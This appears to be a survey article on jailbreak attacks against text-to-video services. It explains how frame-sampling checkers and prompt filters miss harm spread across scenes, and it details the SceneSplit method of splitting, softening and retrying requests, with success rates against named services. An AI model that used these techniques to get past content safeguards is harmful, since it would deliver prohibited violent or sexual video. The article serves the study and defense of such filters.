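# Attacks on text-to-video generators that spread prohibited content across frames and scenes

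## How a text-to-video service makes and checks a clip

A text-to-video model turns a written description into a short video clip. Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and several other companies have opened such models to the public, through apps and through programming interfaces (APIs) that other software can call. The clips are getting longer. In November 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a Google model that makes 15-second clips, 50% longer than before, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026).

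Text-to-video services prohibit some content, such as sexual material and graphic violence. They usually check for it with methods from still-image generation, one for the words of the request and another for individual pictures. Since 2025, researchers have published a series of attacks that exploit the order of events in a video, which a single picture lacks. The attacker spreads the prohibited content over several scenes, or describes only the moments before and after it, so that each part looks harmless on its own.

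### From a prompt to ordered frames

Most current video models use latent diffusion, which Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) describes as the de facto standard for images and video. A clip of 97 frames at 704 by 480 pixels, with three color values per pixel, contains about 98 million numbers, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version called the "latent". In training, developers add random noise to the latents of real videos and train a network to remove it, with a text caption as a guide. To make a new clip, the service starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little more noise on each pass, guided by the prompt. A decoder then expands the result into frames.

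Veo 2 runs this process in what Google calls a "spatio-temporal" latent space, where the block of numbers covers time as well as height and width. The network cleans up the whole clip together, so the last frame can influence the first. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and does not mention diffusion.

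The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the render seed is the value that initializes it. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different clip, with another face, another camera angle, or sometimes another event. The seed can also change whether a request produces a harmful clip that passes a standard frame check. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rendered each harmful request with two seeds and found that this outcome differed between the seeds for 32% of requests.

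A prompt of one or two sentences leaves almost everything about a clip unspecified, and the model fills in the rest based on its training videos, in which objects move continuously and effects follow causes. Suppose a prompt describes a man holding a lit match in a dry forest, and then the same forest in flames, without mentioning that he sets the fire. A clip that jumped from the first moment to the second would look unlike nearly all the training footage, and the smoothest way to connect the two is to show him dropping the match.

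Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, put this as a sum over possible middles:

P(Y | X) = Σ_Z P(Y | Z, X) · P(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the finished video and Z is one possible sequence of events between the described moments. The fewer sequences the prompt rules out, the more the outcome depends on P(Z | X), the model's learned estimate of what usually happens. If most of that probability falls on sequences the service forbids, a prompt that contains nothing forbidden will probably produce a forbidden clip. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is in any given model.

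Providers are unlikely to train their models to lose this ability, because customers want it. The first Sora model could already extend a video or fill in missing frames, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*. Blake (2026) reported in *Gemini Omni Can Now Direct AI Video and Finish in 4K* that Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets users set the first and last frames of a clip and extend a scene to 40 seconds.

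### Prompt filter, generation, frame checker

Chen and colleagues write the service as three nested functions, Y = f_post(g(f_pre(X))). The prompt X first goes through a prompt filter, f_pre, which can refuse it before any video is made. If the prompt passes, the model g makes a video, and an output filter, f_post, either withholds the video or delivers it to the user.

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words and phrases, which is the version Cao and colleagues model. A stronger filter is a language model trained to classify text. *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026), an attack study, uses Meta's Llama Guard 3 to represent this type. Both types save computing power because they can reject a prompt before the service generates any video. But they check only the prompt, so they have no information about what a particular seed will produce.

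The frame checker comes after generation. In the form that Cao and colleagues take as standard, it picks N frames at fixed positions (8 out of 97 in their experiments) and gives each a harm score between 0 and 1. It then keeps the highest score and blocks the clip if that score is above a threshold τ:

block if max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) > τ

With τ = 0.45, the value in their experiments, the service delivers a clip whose eight sampled frames score 0.05, 0.11, 0.08, 0.22, 0.31, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.06, because the highest score, 0.31, is below τ. If the fifth frame scored 0.52 instead, the service would block the clip, even though the other seven scores were unchanged. If the service used the average score, it would deliver this second clip too, because the mean is only about 0.16. The advantage of using the highest score is that harmless footage can't offset one bad frame.

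The rule covers only the frames it samples. Eight evenly spaced frames out of 97 leave 12 or 13 unseen frames between neighbors, or about half a second at 24 frames per second, so a short, openly violent moment can go unseen. A clip that passes this way is a sampling failure, and the remedy is dense checking, which scores every frame. Cao and colleagues tried dense checking on 107 clips that had passed the eight-frame check and that their judge rated harmful. It found an unsafe frame in 35 of them, and the other 72 passed on all 97 frames.

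Besides requiring twelve times as many frames to be scored, dense checking flags harmless clips more often at the same threshold τ, because the highest of 97 scores is never lower than the highest of 8 taken from among them. A provider that wants to keep its false-alarm rate steady has to raise τ, which loses some of the improvement in detection.

The provider derives the threshold τ from that rate. It collects clips it knows to be harmless, finds the highest frame score of each, and decides what share of them it can tolerate blocking by mistake. It then sets τ so that no more than that share scores above it. Cao and colleagues chose 5% and used 30 harmless clips. Five percent of 30 is one and a half clips, so the one or two highest-scoring clips largely determine the threshold. When the researchers redrew the sample at random, τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. A threshold of 0.28 would block the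 first clip in the example above, and one of 0.88 would let the second through. A company with millions of clips can estimate the threshold much more precisely, but it still has to choose the tolerated share, and a stricter checker blocks more of its paying customers' harmless clips.

### What an attacker sees, and what counts as success

The attack studies mostly assume black-box access, in which the attacker, like an ordinary customer, can send prompts and see the results but cannot see the model's weights or the filters. Chen and colleagues also limit the number of queries. Attackers still get some feedback. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for its Veo models, an error message means the input triggered a filter, while fewer videos than requested means the service withheld some of the output. Some errors include a support code for one of twelve categories,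 such as violence or hate. Honest developers need this information to fix their prompts, but attackers can also use it to identify which check to work on.

A judge, usually another AI model, then decides whether the delivered clip is harmful. Studies differ in what they show the judge. In *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a series of frames from each clip and counted a harm score of at least 60 out of 100 as a successful attack. Cao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, rate eight frames in order. Chen and colleagues took one frame every half second from five-second clips and counted a clip as unsafe if any frame was.

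This last rule is the same one the frame checker uses, but applied by the researchers. It can show that a service let an openly unsafe frame through. A study that uses it will undercount clips that are harmful only as a sequence, because the rule can't detect harm when every frame is innocent.

The attack success rate is the share of tries that end in a delivered clip judged harmful. The rate depends on whether a try means a single generation or a target request, which counts as a success if any of several attempts works. Lee and colleagues count target requests and allow up to 15 attempts for each, with a rewritten prompt after each failure. Cao and colleagues report both rates. For one group of requests, submitted without any rewriting, 12.5% of single generations succeeded, and the same generations gave a 32.7% success rate when a request counted as a success if at least one of its four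 seeds worked.

### What providers disclose about their checks

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives the fullest published account. Classifiers examine the text and any images in the prompt, and a flagged prompt produces no video. After generation, OpenAI checks video frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. The checks include classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a text-and-image model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Users who may be under 18 get stricter settings.

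So OpenAI's checks went beyond the plain frame checker described above. A written description of a whole scene could in principle record that a man set fire to a forest, even if no frame shows it clearly. It is hard to tell whether it did, because OpenAI does not disclose how many frames it sampled, whether the monitor received them in order, how much video each description covered or what thresholds it used. A later summary, Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, gives no more detail than "multiple video frames".

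OpenAI published test results, which is unusual. Testers wrote thousands of adversarial prompts, and OpenAI ran them through a version of the model built to comply with requests. It then measured how its production checks handled the output.

| Category | Unsafe output missed | Harmless output blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.5% | 1.3% |
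| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |

These are good numbers for a single clip, but a check that stops 95% of unsafe clips can still be beaten on most requests if an attacker keeps trying. This partly explains how Lee and colleagues could report success on 68.6% of requests against the same service. If each unsafe violent clip has a 4.9% chance of slipping through and an attacker makes 15 of them, at least one gets through about 53% of the time. This estimate assumes that the attempts are independent and that each produces an unsafe clip, and neither assumption will hold exactly. The two teams also graded clips differently. OpenAI's table gives no separate figure for harm that lies in the sequence, so a good average could hide a weakness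 there.

Google discloses less. Its Veo guidelines list the categories of harm and confirm that it filters both prompts and finished videos, but they don't explain how it inspects a video. The newer Gemini Omni Flash card, from May 2026, describes human and automated attempts to break the model before release. The card mentions only "advanced production filters" and SynthID, Google's watermark, for the live service. The watermark helps people recognize a clip as AI-made after it has spread, but it doesn't stop the service from delivering a prohibited clip.

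For several other services, the available information comes from outside testing. *SPARK* (2025), another attack study, ran 50 random attack trials and inferred from the API's replies which filters the commercial services had. Chen and colleagues list PixVerse and ByteDance's Seedance as filtering both prompts and videos, and Kling and MiniMax's Hailuo as filtering only videos. They list no built-in filters for Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, three open models that anyone can download and run. A refusal shows that some filter exists but reveals very little about what the filter examined.

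Because no vendor's deployed system is observable, Cao and colleagues built the standard checks themselves from open-source parts, and they claim results only for checks of that type. Experiments on live services, by contrast, show that a real system failed but not which part of it failed.

### Which of the tested services remain

Two of the services that appear most often in this literature have closed or changed since the tests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Gray (2026), in *Sora UK 2026*, describes the closure as worldwide, and The Information, in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, reports that OpenAI dropped the model as well as the app. Google shut down Veo 2 on June 30, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. Google Cloud's *Model versions* gives the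 same date for Veo 3.0 and no retirement date for Veo 3.1, but the Tech Dev Notes log lists a shutdown date of October 22, 2026 for the preview versions of Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API.

*The Price of Consistency* (September 2026), the most recent attack study in the table below, tested xAI's Grok Imagine, Hailuo 2.3 and Sora 2.

| Service | Versions tested | Latest evidence of its status |
|---|---|---|
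| Sora (OpenAI) | Sora 2 | Closed April 26, 2026 |
| Veo (Google) | Veo 2, Veo 3.1 | Veo 2 closed June 30, 2026; Google was still directing Veo 2 users to Veo 3.1 in September |
| Hailuo (MiniMax) | T2V-01-Director, 02, 2.3 | Version 2.3 in a study of September 2026 |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | No version given | In a study of September 2026 |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | v1.0, 2.1 Master | v1 in a study of July 2026 |
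| Seedance (ByteDance) | 1.0 Pro | In a study of July 2026, no version given |
| PixVerse | V5 | In a study of 2026 |
| Luma | Ray2 | In a study of 2025 |

A version name identifies the model that makes the video. The provider can change the filters around that model at any time without changing the name, so a test result describes the filters as they were during the test, even if the version is still for sale. None of the studies in the table tested Gemini Omni, the model family that Google now promotes for video.

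## What it means for harm to lie in a sequence

A prohibited clip can get past a service's checks for several reasons, and attack studies often count these cases together. Sometimes one frame plainly breaks the rules, but the checker scored it too low or never looked at it. In other clips, no single frame breaks the rules, and only someone who watches the whole clip would object. Checking more frames helps only when there is a bad frame to find.

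*TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a pickpocket. A man approaches a pedestrian, reaches out to touch the pedestrian's clothing, and walks away. No single moment is enough to show a crime, but in sequence they can depict a theft. For a service that forbids videos of theft, small changes to this clip produce four cases that call for different remedies.

### One theft, four cases

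In an open violation, every part of the prompt looks harmless, but at least one frame breaks the rules on its own. The prompt might mention only a person approaching a stranger and then leaving, and the model might fill the gap with a close-up of two fingers pulling a wallet from a coat pocket. Anyone would recognize theft from that frame alone. The attack has passed the prompt filter, so whether the video is blocked now depends on how the frame checker scores the close-up.

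In a sampling failure, the same close-up is so brief that it falls between the frames the checker samples.

If the clip leaves out the close-up, no frame has to break the rules. The clip might instead show the man brushing against the pedestrian in a crowd, the pedestrian searching an empty pocket, and the man dropping a wallet into a drawer that already holds six others. Each shot has an innocent explanation, since crowds jostle, people lose things, and lost-property offices have drawers full of wallets. We can call this cumulative harm, because the shots together suggest a theft, whatever order they appear in.

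Order-dependent harm needs the frames in a particular order. Picture three stills. The man stands a few steps from the pedestrian with empty hands, then his hand is on the pedestrian's coat, then he is a few steps away again, holding a wallet. Reverse them and he arrives with a wallet and leaves without it, so he seems to be returning something the pedestrian dropped. (In a real video, reversal would also make him walk backward, which viewers would probably notice.)

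| Case | Eight-frame check | Every-frame check | Harm when the frames change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open violation | Can catch it | Can catch it | Remains |
| Sampling failure | Misses it | Can catch it | Remains |
| Cumulative harm | Misses it | Misses it | Remains |
| Order-dependent harm | Misses it | Misses it | Disappears in at least one order |

Only cumulative and order-dependent harms count as sequence harm. Open violations and sampling failures do not, even when the attack manipulates time cleverly, because the resulting clip contains a frame that a good enough image classifier could catch.

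### The permutation test

Cao and colleagues define order-dependence formally. Write a clip of T frames as V = [f₁, …, f_T], and let π be a permutation, meaning a rule for putting those frames in another order. V_π is the reordered clip. The harm score h(V; c), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the clip depicts a prohibited concept c to a person or model that takes in the frames in order. The score is order-dependent for c if there is some clip and some permutation for which

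h(V; c) ≠ h(V_π; c)

This is too generous as a test of a single clip. A judge's score moves a little under almost any change, and a drop from 0.81 to 0.80 means nothing. For their proof about order-blind checks, Cao and colleagues use a stronger condition with a threshold θ, which they set at 0.5:

h(V; c) > θ ≥ h(V_π; c) for some π

To pass the test, the original clip must count as harmful and at least one reordering must count as harmless. The three stills of the theft can be arranged in six orders. If a judge scored the original 0.8 and the version in which the man returns the wallet 0.1, the clip would pass. The clip with the drawer of wallets would fail if all six of its orders scored above 0.5.

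A single harmless reordering of a clip's frames shows that the harm depends on their order. A clip that stays harmful after a few shuffles may still have a harmless order that nobody tried, because a real clip of 97 frames has about 10¹⁵² possible orders, too many to test.

Flashing lights show how easily this can go wrong. Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, a set of safety and reliability tests for video models, include rapid flashing that can trigger photosensitive epilepsy. A single frame of such a clip is just bright or dark. Put all the bright frames first and the screen changes brightness only once, so the harm is order-dependent. But a random shuffle wouldn't reveal this. If half the frames are bright, neighboring frames in a shuffled clip differ about half the time, and at 24 frames per second the screen still switches about 12 times a second. A tester who tried only random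 shuffles would wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter. (Potter and colleagues gave their own judge ten frames from each clip of under ten seconds, probably too few to tell a strobe from a slow change of lighting.)

Action recognition researchers shuffled video frames well before anyone applied the technique to safety. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) compared a network's accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames, and found that order was critical on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) proposed showing shuffled videos to people instead and measuring how much worse they became at recognizing each action, because the result of testing a network depends on the network chosen.

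The value of h is likewise only as reliable as the judge used to measure it. Shuffling also destroys smooth motion as well as order, so a judge might give a lower score simply because the clip looks broken. Cao and colleagues checked for this by having their judge score the same eight frames from each of 64 clips in four different orders.

| Order of the eight frames | Average harm score | Clips still judged harmful |
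|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 87.5% |
| Shuffled in pairs, with each pair kept intact | 0.58 | 71.9% |
| Fully shuffled | 0.51 | 60.9% |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 48.4% |

Reversing a clip lowered the score most, even though it keeps every frame next to its old neighbors, so broken motion can't be the whole explanation. A reversed clip probably scores lower because it often shows a different, harmless event, like the returned wallet, while a shuffled clip lets the judge guess at the original order.

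The judge still labeled 61% of the fully shuffled clips harmful. The harm in those clips could be cumulative, or the judge could be bad at recognizing order. Poor recognition of order probably explains much of the result, because people who watched shuffled versions of these clips objected to far fewer of them than the judge did.

A pass on every frame doesn't show that a clip's harm depends on the order of its frames. It rules out a sampling failure, but a clip with cumulative harm would also pass, and so would one with an openly unsafe frame that the checker scored too low. Cao and colleagues sometimes treat a clip as order-dependent merely because every frame passed, and write that its harm "exists only in the ordering". They do acknowledge that the checker may have scored an unsafe frame too low, since they define "passing" by the scores of Q16, the open image classifier they used to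 check frames, and not by human labels. A tester has to reorder the clip to separate order-dependent harm from the other cases.

### The three temporal categories of T2VSafetyBench

The idea that a video can be harmful even when each of its frames is harmless entered this literature in 2024 with *T2VSafetyBench*, by Miao, Zhu and colleagues. The benchmark contains 5,151 test prompts in 14 categories, which they drew from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and from a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. Three of the categories are "temporal risks", in which the whole sequence presents unsafe content "through continuity between frames".

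Sequential action risk covers actions whose individual frames are benign but whose continuous sequence is not. The three-still theft is an example. Frame order should matter in most of these cases because actions have a direction, so taking becomes giving when played backward. The definition doesn't require order to matter, though, so the drawer of wallets would also qualify.

In dynamic variation risk, something unsafe appears as one object turns into another. In one example clip, a man turns into a pig. Neither a man nor a pig breaks any rule, so the insult lies in the change. But unlike the definition of sequential action, this one doesn't require the frames to be harmless. If an object turns into something prohibited and stays that way, the clip is an open violation, and if the prohibited form appears only briefly, it may be a sampling failure. Cao and colleagues left this category out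 and took their test requests from the other two.

Coherent contextual risk arises when a viewer links elements that appear at different times, "such as harmful subtitles". In the benchmark's example, a billboard shows half of a swear word and then the other half, which is order-dependent harm. Other clips in the category could be cumulative, for example if a caption and a picture shown at different times are offensive together in either order. A subtitle that is offensive by itself is an open violation if the checker can read on-screen text.

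So none of the three categories matches one case exactly. Miao and colleagues ran 689 of the prompts on nine video models and had GPT-4o and volunteers rate the clips. How well GPT-4o agreed with the volunteers varied considerably by category. The rates below are averages over the nine models.

| Category | Rated unsafe by GPT-4o | Rated unsafe by people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential action | 42% | 44% | 0.75 |
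| Dynamic variation | 44% | 47% | 0.70 |
| Coherent context | 41% | 27% | 0.63 |

Coherent context had the lowest correlation of all 14 categories. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may not fully understand harm that emerges when a viewer links elements over time. But GPT-4o flagged more of these clips than people did for every one of the nine models, so it mostly wasn't missing harm that people saw. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o received the original prompt along with the frames. It was told to judge only the frames, but knowing the intended meaning makes it easier to find.

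### How later studies blur the cases

Much of the later confusion comes from treating harm hidden from the prompt filter as if it were also hidden from the frame checker. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of defenses, describes "temporally emergent risk", in which a harmless-looking prompt leads to an unsafe video because the model continues the story. Its example is an argument in a parking lot that turns physical. The prompt doesn't mention a fight, but the clip may well show one, and if it does, the violation is visible in the frames.

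Their formulas come closer to the distinction. One rule, S_stat, gives each frame a 1 if it is unsafe and a 0 otherwise, and another, S_dyn, does the same for every continuous stretch of frames. The clip's scores are the highest values found:

R_stat = max S_stat(v_t) over all frames t

R_dyn = max S_dyn(v_t₁, …, v_t₂) over all stretches from t₁ to t₂

Zou and colleagues call a video unsafe if either score is 1, which is sensible for a defense, which should stop both kinds of harm. Sequence harm is narrower and requires both R_stat = 0 and R_dyn = 1. R_dyn = 1 alone doesn't show that the harm needs a sequence, because a stretch can be one frame long. Their method also scores "transition risk", a change from one state to another that escalates toward harm even if both states are acceptable. This is the part of their scheme that corresponds to order-dependent harm, because such a change has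 a direction.

The attack studies blur the cases mainly in how they count successes. Chen and colleagues describe only the start and end of an event, but they count a clip as unsafe if any sampled frame is unsafe, so every success they record contains at least one frame that their judge considers openly unsafe. Lee and colleagues compare scene splitting to the temporal categories of T2VSafetyBench, but in nine of the eleven categories they test, including violence and gore, a single frame can be openly unsafe.

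Fang and colleagues introduce their attack with the pickpocket example, but they test it on violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content, and on none of the temporal categories. Their strictest measure of success also requires the danger to persist over time. Persistence is nearly the opposite of harm that lies in a sequence, because a danger that stays on screen is easier to find in a single frame.

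Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TempJail*, an attack on models that animate a still picture, similarly object that most existing attacks aim for harmful static content in a few frames. This seems right, so a high attack success rate in studies of those attacks is usually not evidence that sequence harm is common.

### Hard examples

A swear word split across frames seems to be a clear case of order-dependent harm. The letters S, T, O and P, for example, can spell "stop", "spot" or "post", depending on their order. A checker that reads the text in each frame separately finds only fragments. Viewers have to remember the earlier letters, but practically everyone who knows the language will read the same word.

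Video models may not be able to produce such a clip. Potter and colleagues tested seven of them in 2025 on prompts that called for readable text, and the models scored between 0.4% and 60%. Cao and colleagues tried four phrasings of each request for coherent-context harm, with four seeds per phrasing, and no phrasing succeeded on more than about 4% of the requests. They attribute this to the "invented semantic link" that such harm needs, but their main test model may also have been bad at lettering, a limitation that better models would remove. Miao and colleagues likewise warn that some of the models they tested looked safe in the temporal categories only because they couldn't yet produce the required actions and transformations.

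A false news event is harder to classify. Suppose a clip shows a closed bank, a long line of people outside it, and a worried newsreader. Each shot is ordinary, but a viewer who sees all three, in any order, would conclude that the bank has failed. If the bank is fine, this is cumulative harm. But the clip is false only because the bank hasn't failed, and no judge could tell that by watching it. T2VSafetyBench lists misinformation under societal risks rather than temporal ones, and a single still picture of a fire that never happened can mislead just as well.

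The order of shots matters when the false claim is about cause. If a clip shows a crowd throwing bottles and then a police line advancing, the police seem to be responding. If the shots are swapped, the crowd seems to be defending itself. Which version is false depends on what happened that day, so for this kind of harm h has to take the facts as an input along with the clip.

A gradual change of a face can fall under any of the four cases. Suppose a stranger's face slowly becomes that of a well-known politician, on a service that forbids the likeness of public figures. The final frames are an open violation, however gradual the change. If the politician appears only for a moment in the middle, the clip may be a sampling failure. Now suppose the service allows the politician's face but forbids demeaning people, and the face turns into an animal's. The first and last frames are each acceptable,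 and the meaning comes from the link between them. Reversing the clip may not remove the insult, since an animal turning into a politician is about as demeaning, and the harm is then cumulative. Some of the half-changed frames may also be insulting by themselves.

The most awkward example is an act that happens off screen. A man walks into a shop with an empty bag, the camera stays outside, and he hurries out with a full one. Viewers infer a theft, but if the order is reversed, they infer a delivery. The clip therefore passes the permutation test for order-dependent harm, although it doesn't depict a theft in any order and the man may have paid and had an innocent reason to hurry. The test only detects whether changing the order changes viewers' conclusion, so it can't show whether the footage justified their original one.

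### What the clip shows and what the viewer adds

Viewers have to infer some of the meaning of any video or still picture. One of the discrimination examples in T2VSafetyBench shows students eating a food that their religion forbids. A viewer without outside knowledge would see only a meal and miss the insult. Miao and colleagues note that human reviewers' judgments depend on their culture, which may have biased the ratings.

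How much the viewer has to infer varies, however. Flashing lights require no inference, because the seizure doesn't depend on what the viewer thinks. A split word requires very little. The three-still theft requires more, since the viewer has to assume that the wallet came out of the coat, and the man with the bag requires even more.

Current measurements don't separate what a clip shows from what the viewer adds, and the way researchers ask the question probably makes viewers add more. Cao and colleagues asked their judge whether the clip depicted an unsafe action or theme that emerges from the sequence of frames, and they described the concept to their human raters in the same words. Miao and colleagues showed their volunteers definitions and examples of each kind of harm before they rated the clips. Someone who has just been told to look for a hidden harm will read more into a man with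 a full bag than someone who comes across the clip online. Researchers would learn more by first asking viewers to describe the clip and counting how many mention a theft unprompted.

Even with better measurement, whoever writes the content policy has to decide whether to forbid only what the frames show or whatever most viewers would conclude from them. An attacker can get around the narrower rule by moving the act off screen and delivering nearly the same message, but under the broader one moderators will block a lot of ordinary drama, which relies on this kind of suggestion.

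Where to draw the line probably depends on why the provider bans the content. Graphic injury is harmful to look at, so a clip that only implies it avoids most of the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Misinformation does harm through what people come to believe, so if viewers conclude that a false event happened, it hardly matters whether any frame depicts it. For theft, the answer depends on the provider's concern. A provider that doesn't want to teach people how to pick pockets should worry about clips that show the technique, which the clip of the man with the bag doesn't. If the concern is that videos make theft look easy and fun, a clip that keeps the theft off-screen does that just as well.

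## Splitting a request into scenes and shots

Suppose a prompt lists three scenes: a bicycle locked outside a library, a man glancing over his shoulder, and the same man riding away while a broken lock lies on the ground. None of the scenes mentions a theft. But a model has few ways to connect all three in one short clip, and most of them show the man stealing the bicycle.

Scene splitting rewrites a prohibited request as a list of scenes. Lee and colleagues published a version called SceneSplit at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The attacker sends all the scenes to the service as one prompt, and the service returns one clip.

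### The argument behind SceneSplit

The case for the attack has three premises:

1. Each scene alone leaves the model free to make a wide range of clips, most of them safe.
2. Together, the scenes narrow that range.
3. The narrowed range consists mostly of the prohibited content.

The scenes have to rule out innocent clips in particular, not just narrow the range of possible clips, which any added detail does. A prompt for a red bicycle in the rain allows fewer clips than a prompt for a bicycle, but it is no more likely to produce a theft.

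A language model divides the request into two to five scenes and softens the wording. If the service blocks the prompt or the clip turns out harmless, the program revises one scene and tries again. It makes up to 15 attempts per request, with five for each of three splits. The program also records the splits that worked and reuses them as a starting point for similar requests.

### A test on five prompts

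Lee and colleagues tested the premises directly, though on a very small scale. They took five prompts of three scenes each and made three clips from every combination of scenes: each scene alone, each pair, and all three. To measure how much the clips varied, they had one model write a caption for each clip and another turn the captions into vectors, and then computed

variety = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of captions

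Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so three identical captions would score 0.

| Scenes in the prompt | Variety | Unsafe clips out of three |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Two | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| All three | 0.08 | 2.2 |

These figures are averages over the five prompts. The unsafe clips were 4 of the 45 made from a single scene, 14 of the 45 made from two scenes, and 11 of the 15 made from all three.

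A clip with three scenes has three chances to contain something objectionable, but this explains only part of the increase, at least for these five prompts. The three scenes alone produced unsafe clips at rates of 1 in 15, 1 in 15 and 2 in 15. If they contributed independently, about 24% of the combined clips would be unsafe, but the actual figure was 73%.

These three-scene prompts may be unusual, however. Lee and colleagues don't say how they chose them, and if they took them from successful attacks, the high count for all three scenes partly reflects that choice. Three-scene prompts also made up only 10.5% of the successful attacks on Veo 2, while 38.4% had four scenes and 50.6% had five. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the prompts with harmless stories split in the same way, which would have shown how much variety falls just because a prompt gets longer.

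The premise that each scene is safe alone is also only partly true. Some scenes in Lee and colleagues' example prompts are graphic or sexual by themselves. OpenAI's text-moderation tool gave the split prompts lower harm scores than the originals, but the scores were not always low. In those cases, the attack softened the request and spread it across scenes without making every scene harmless.

In a larger test, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, wrote requests by hand in which each clause really was harmless but the clauses together suggested something unsafe. They gave 132 of these to a small open model and found harm in 16.7% of the videos, compared with 2.7% for everyday scenes. The 16.7% rate is far below the earlier 73%. Ordinary requests in risky settings, such as an amateur boxing match, led to harm more often, in 23.8%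 of videos. Harmless parts can lead a model to prohibited content, but they don't do so reliably without the kind of tuning that SceneSplit adds.

The tuning can make the clip match the original request less closely. When Lee and colleagues softened the wording more aggressively, success on Veo 2 rose from 78.2% to 80.9%, while the average similarity between the request and the clip's caption fell from 0.53 to 0.51. The judge scores how harmful a clip is, so a successful attack may not produce the clip the attacker wanted.

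### What splitting adds in a single attempt

SceneSplit changes both the structure and the wording of a request. To separate the effects of the two, Lee and colleagues sent 220 requests, 20 from each of eleven categories in T2VSafetyBench, in four different forms. They made one attempt per request. The figures are the share of requests that produced a clip judged harmful.

| Form of the request | Veo 2 | Hailuo |
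|---|---|---|
| Direct, as the benchmark has it | 33.1% | 40.9% |
| Softer wording only | 30.0% | 42.7% |
| Splitting only | 37.7% | 53.6% |
| Splitting and softer wording | 42.7% | 56.4% |

On Veo 2, splitting alone succeeded on 10 more requests than the direct form. With 220 requests in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On Hailuo the gap was 28 requests, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Softer wording alone made little difference on either service.

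Hailuo's figures support the idea that dividing a request into scenes matters more than polite language. But the direct requests already succeeded at least a third of the time, and some weren't very direct, since the benchmark includes prompts adapted from attacks on image generators. In a matched test on an open model, Cao and colleagues found no significant gain from splitting a request compared with leaving it unmodified.

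### Where the headline figures come from

The full SceneSplit attack succeeded on 68.6% to 84.1% of requests across five commercial services. Lee and colleagues compared it with sending the request directly and with RPG-RT, an attack on image generators, which they allowed up to 15 rewrites.

| Service | Direct request | RPG-RT | SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
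| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |

RPG-RT is the fairer comparison, because the figures for the direct request match those from the single-attempt test. But Lee and colleagues trained RPG-RT only on Veo 2, to save money, and that is where it came closest to SceneSplit. The limited training may partly explain its weaker results on the other services.

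Most of SceneSplit's advantage over the direct request comes from repeated attempts. On Veo 2, success rose from 33.1% for the direct request to 42.7% for one split prompt, 60.9% with up to five attempts and 78.2% with up to fifteen. About four fifths of the gain came after the first attempt.

Some of that gain comes from revising the prompt, not just from trying again. When Lee and colleagues replaced revision with a completely new split each time, five attempts succeeded on only 46.4% of requests, compared with 42.7% for one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 42.7% chance of success, five attempts would succeed on 94% of requests. The failures must therefore have been concentrated on the same requests, which rarely succeeded with a new split.

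Removing the record of past successes also lowered the share of requests that succeeded within 15 attempts, from 78.2% to 69.1%. The record starts empty and fills up during the attack, so the higher figure applies to someone who works through many similar requests. A person with a single request would have no earlier successes to reuse.

Lee and colleagues don't report how often the direct request would succeed with 15 tries. That comparison would help, because a new render seed can turn a failure into a success with no change to the prompt. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to wrongly rate a clip harmful. The program stops at the first clip the judge rates harmful and counts it as a success. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless clips, about 26% of requests would produce a false success within 15 harmless clips.

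An attacker who pays for each clip might still find these odds attractive. On Veo 2, the attack took an average of 5.5 attempts and a little over five minutes per request. It worked about equally well when Lee and colleagues used other language models to write the scenes, with success rates between 76.4% and 78.6%. A service could make the attack harder by suspending accounts after several blocked prompts, but judging by the figure for five attempts, it would probably have to act quickly.

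Success rates differed widely between kinds of content, which the averages don't show. On Sora 2, SceneSplit succeeded on 95% of requests for violence and 10% of those for pornography. Direct requests for pornography never succeeded. Each of these rates comes from only 20 requests, so one request changes it by five percentage points.

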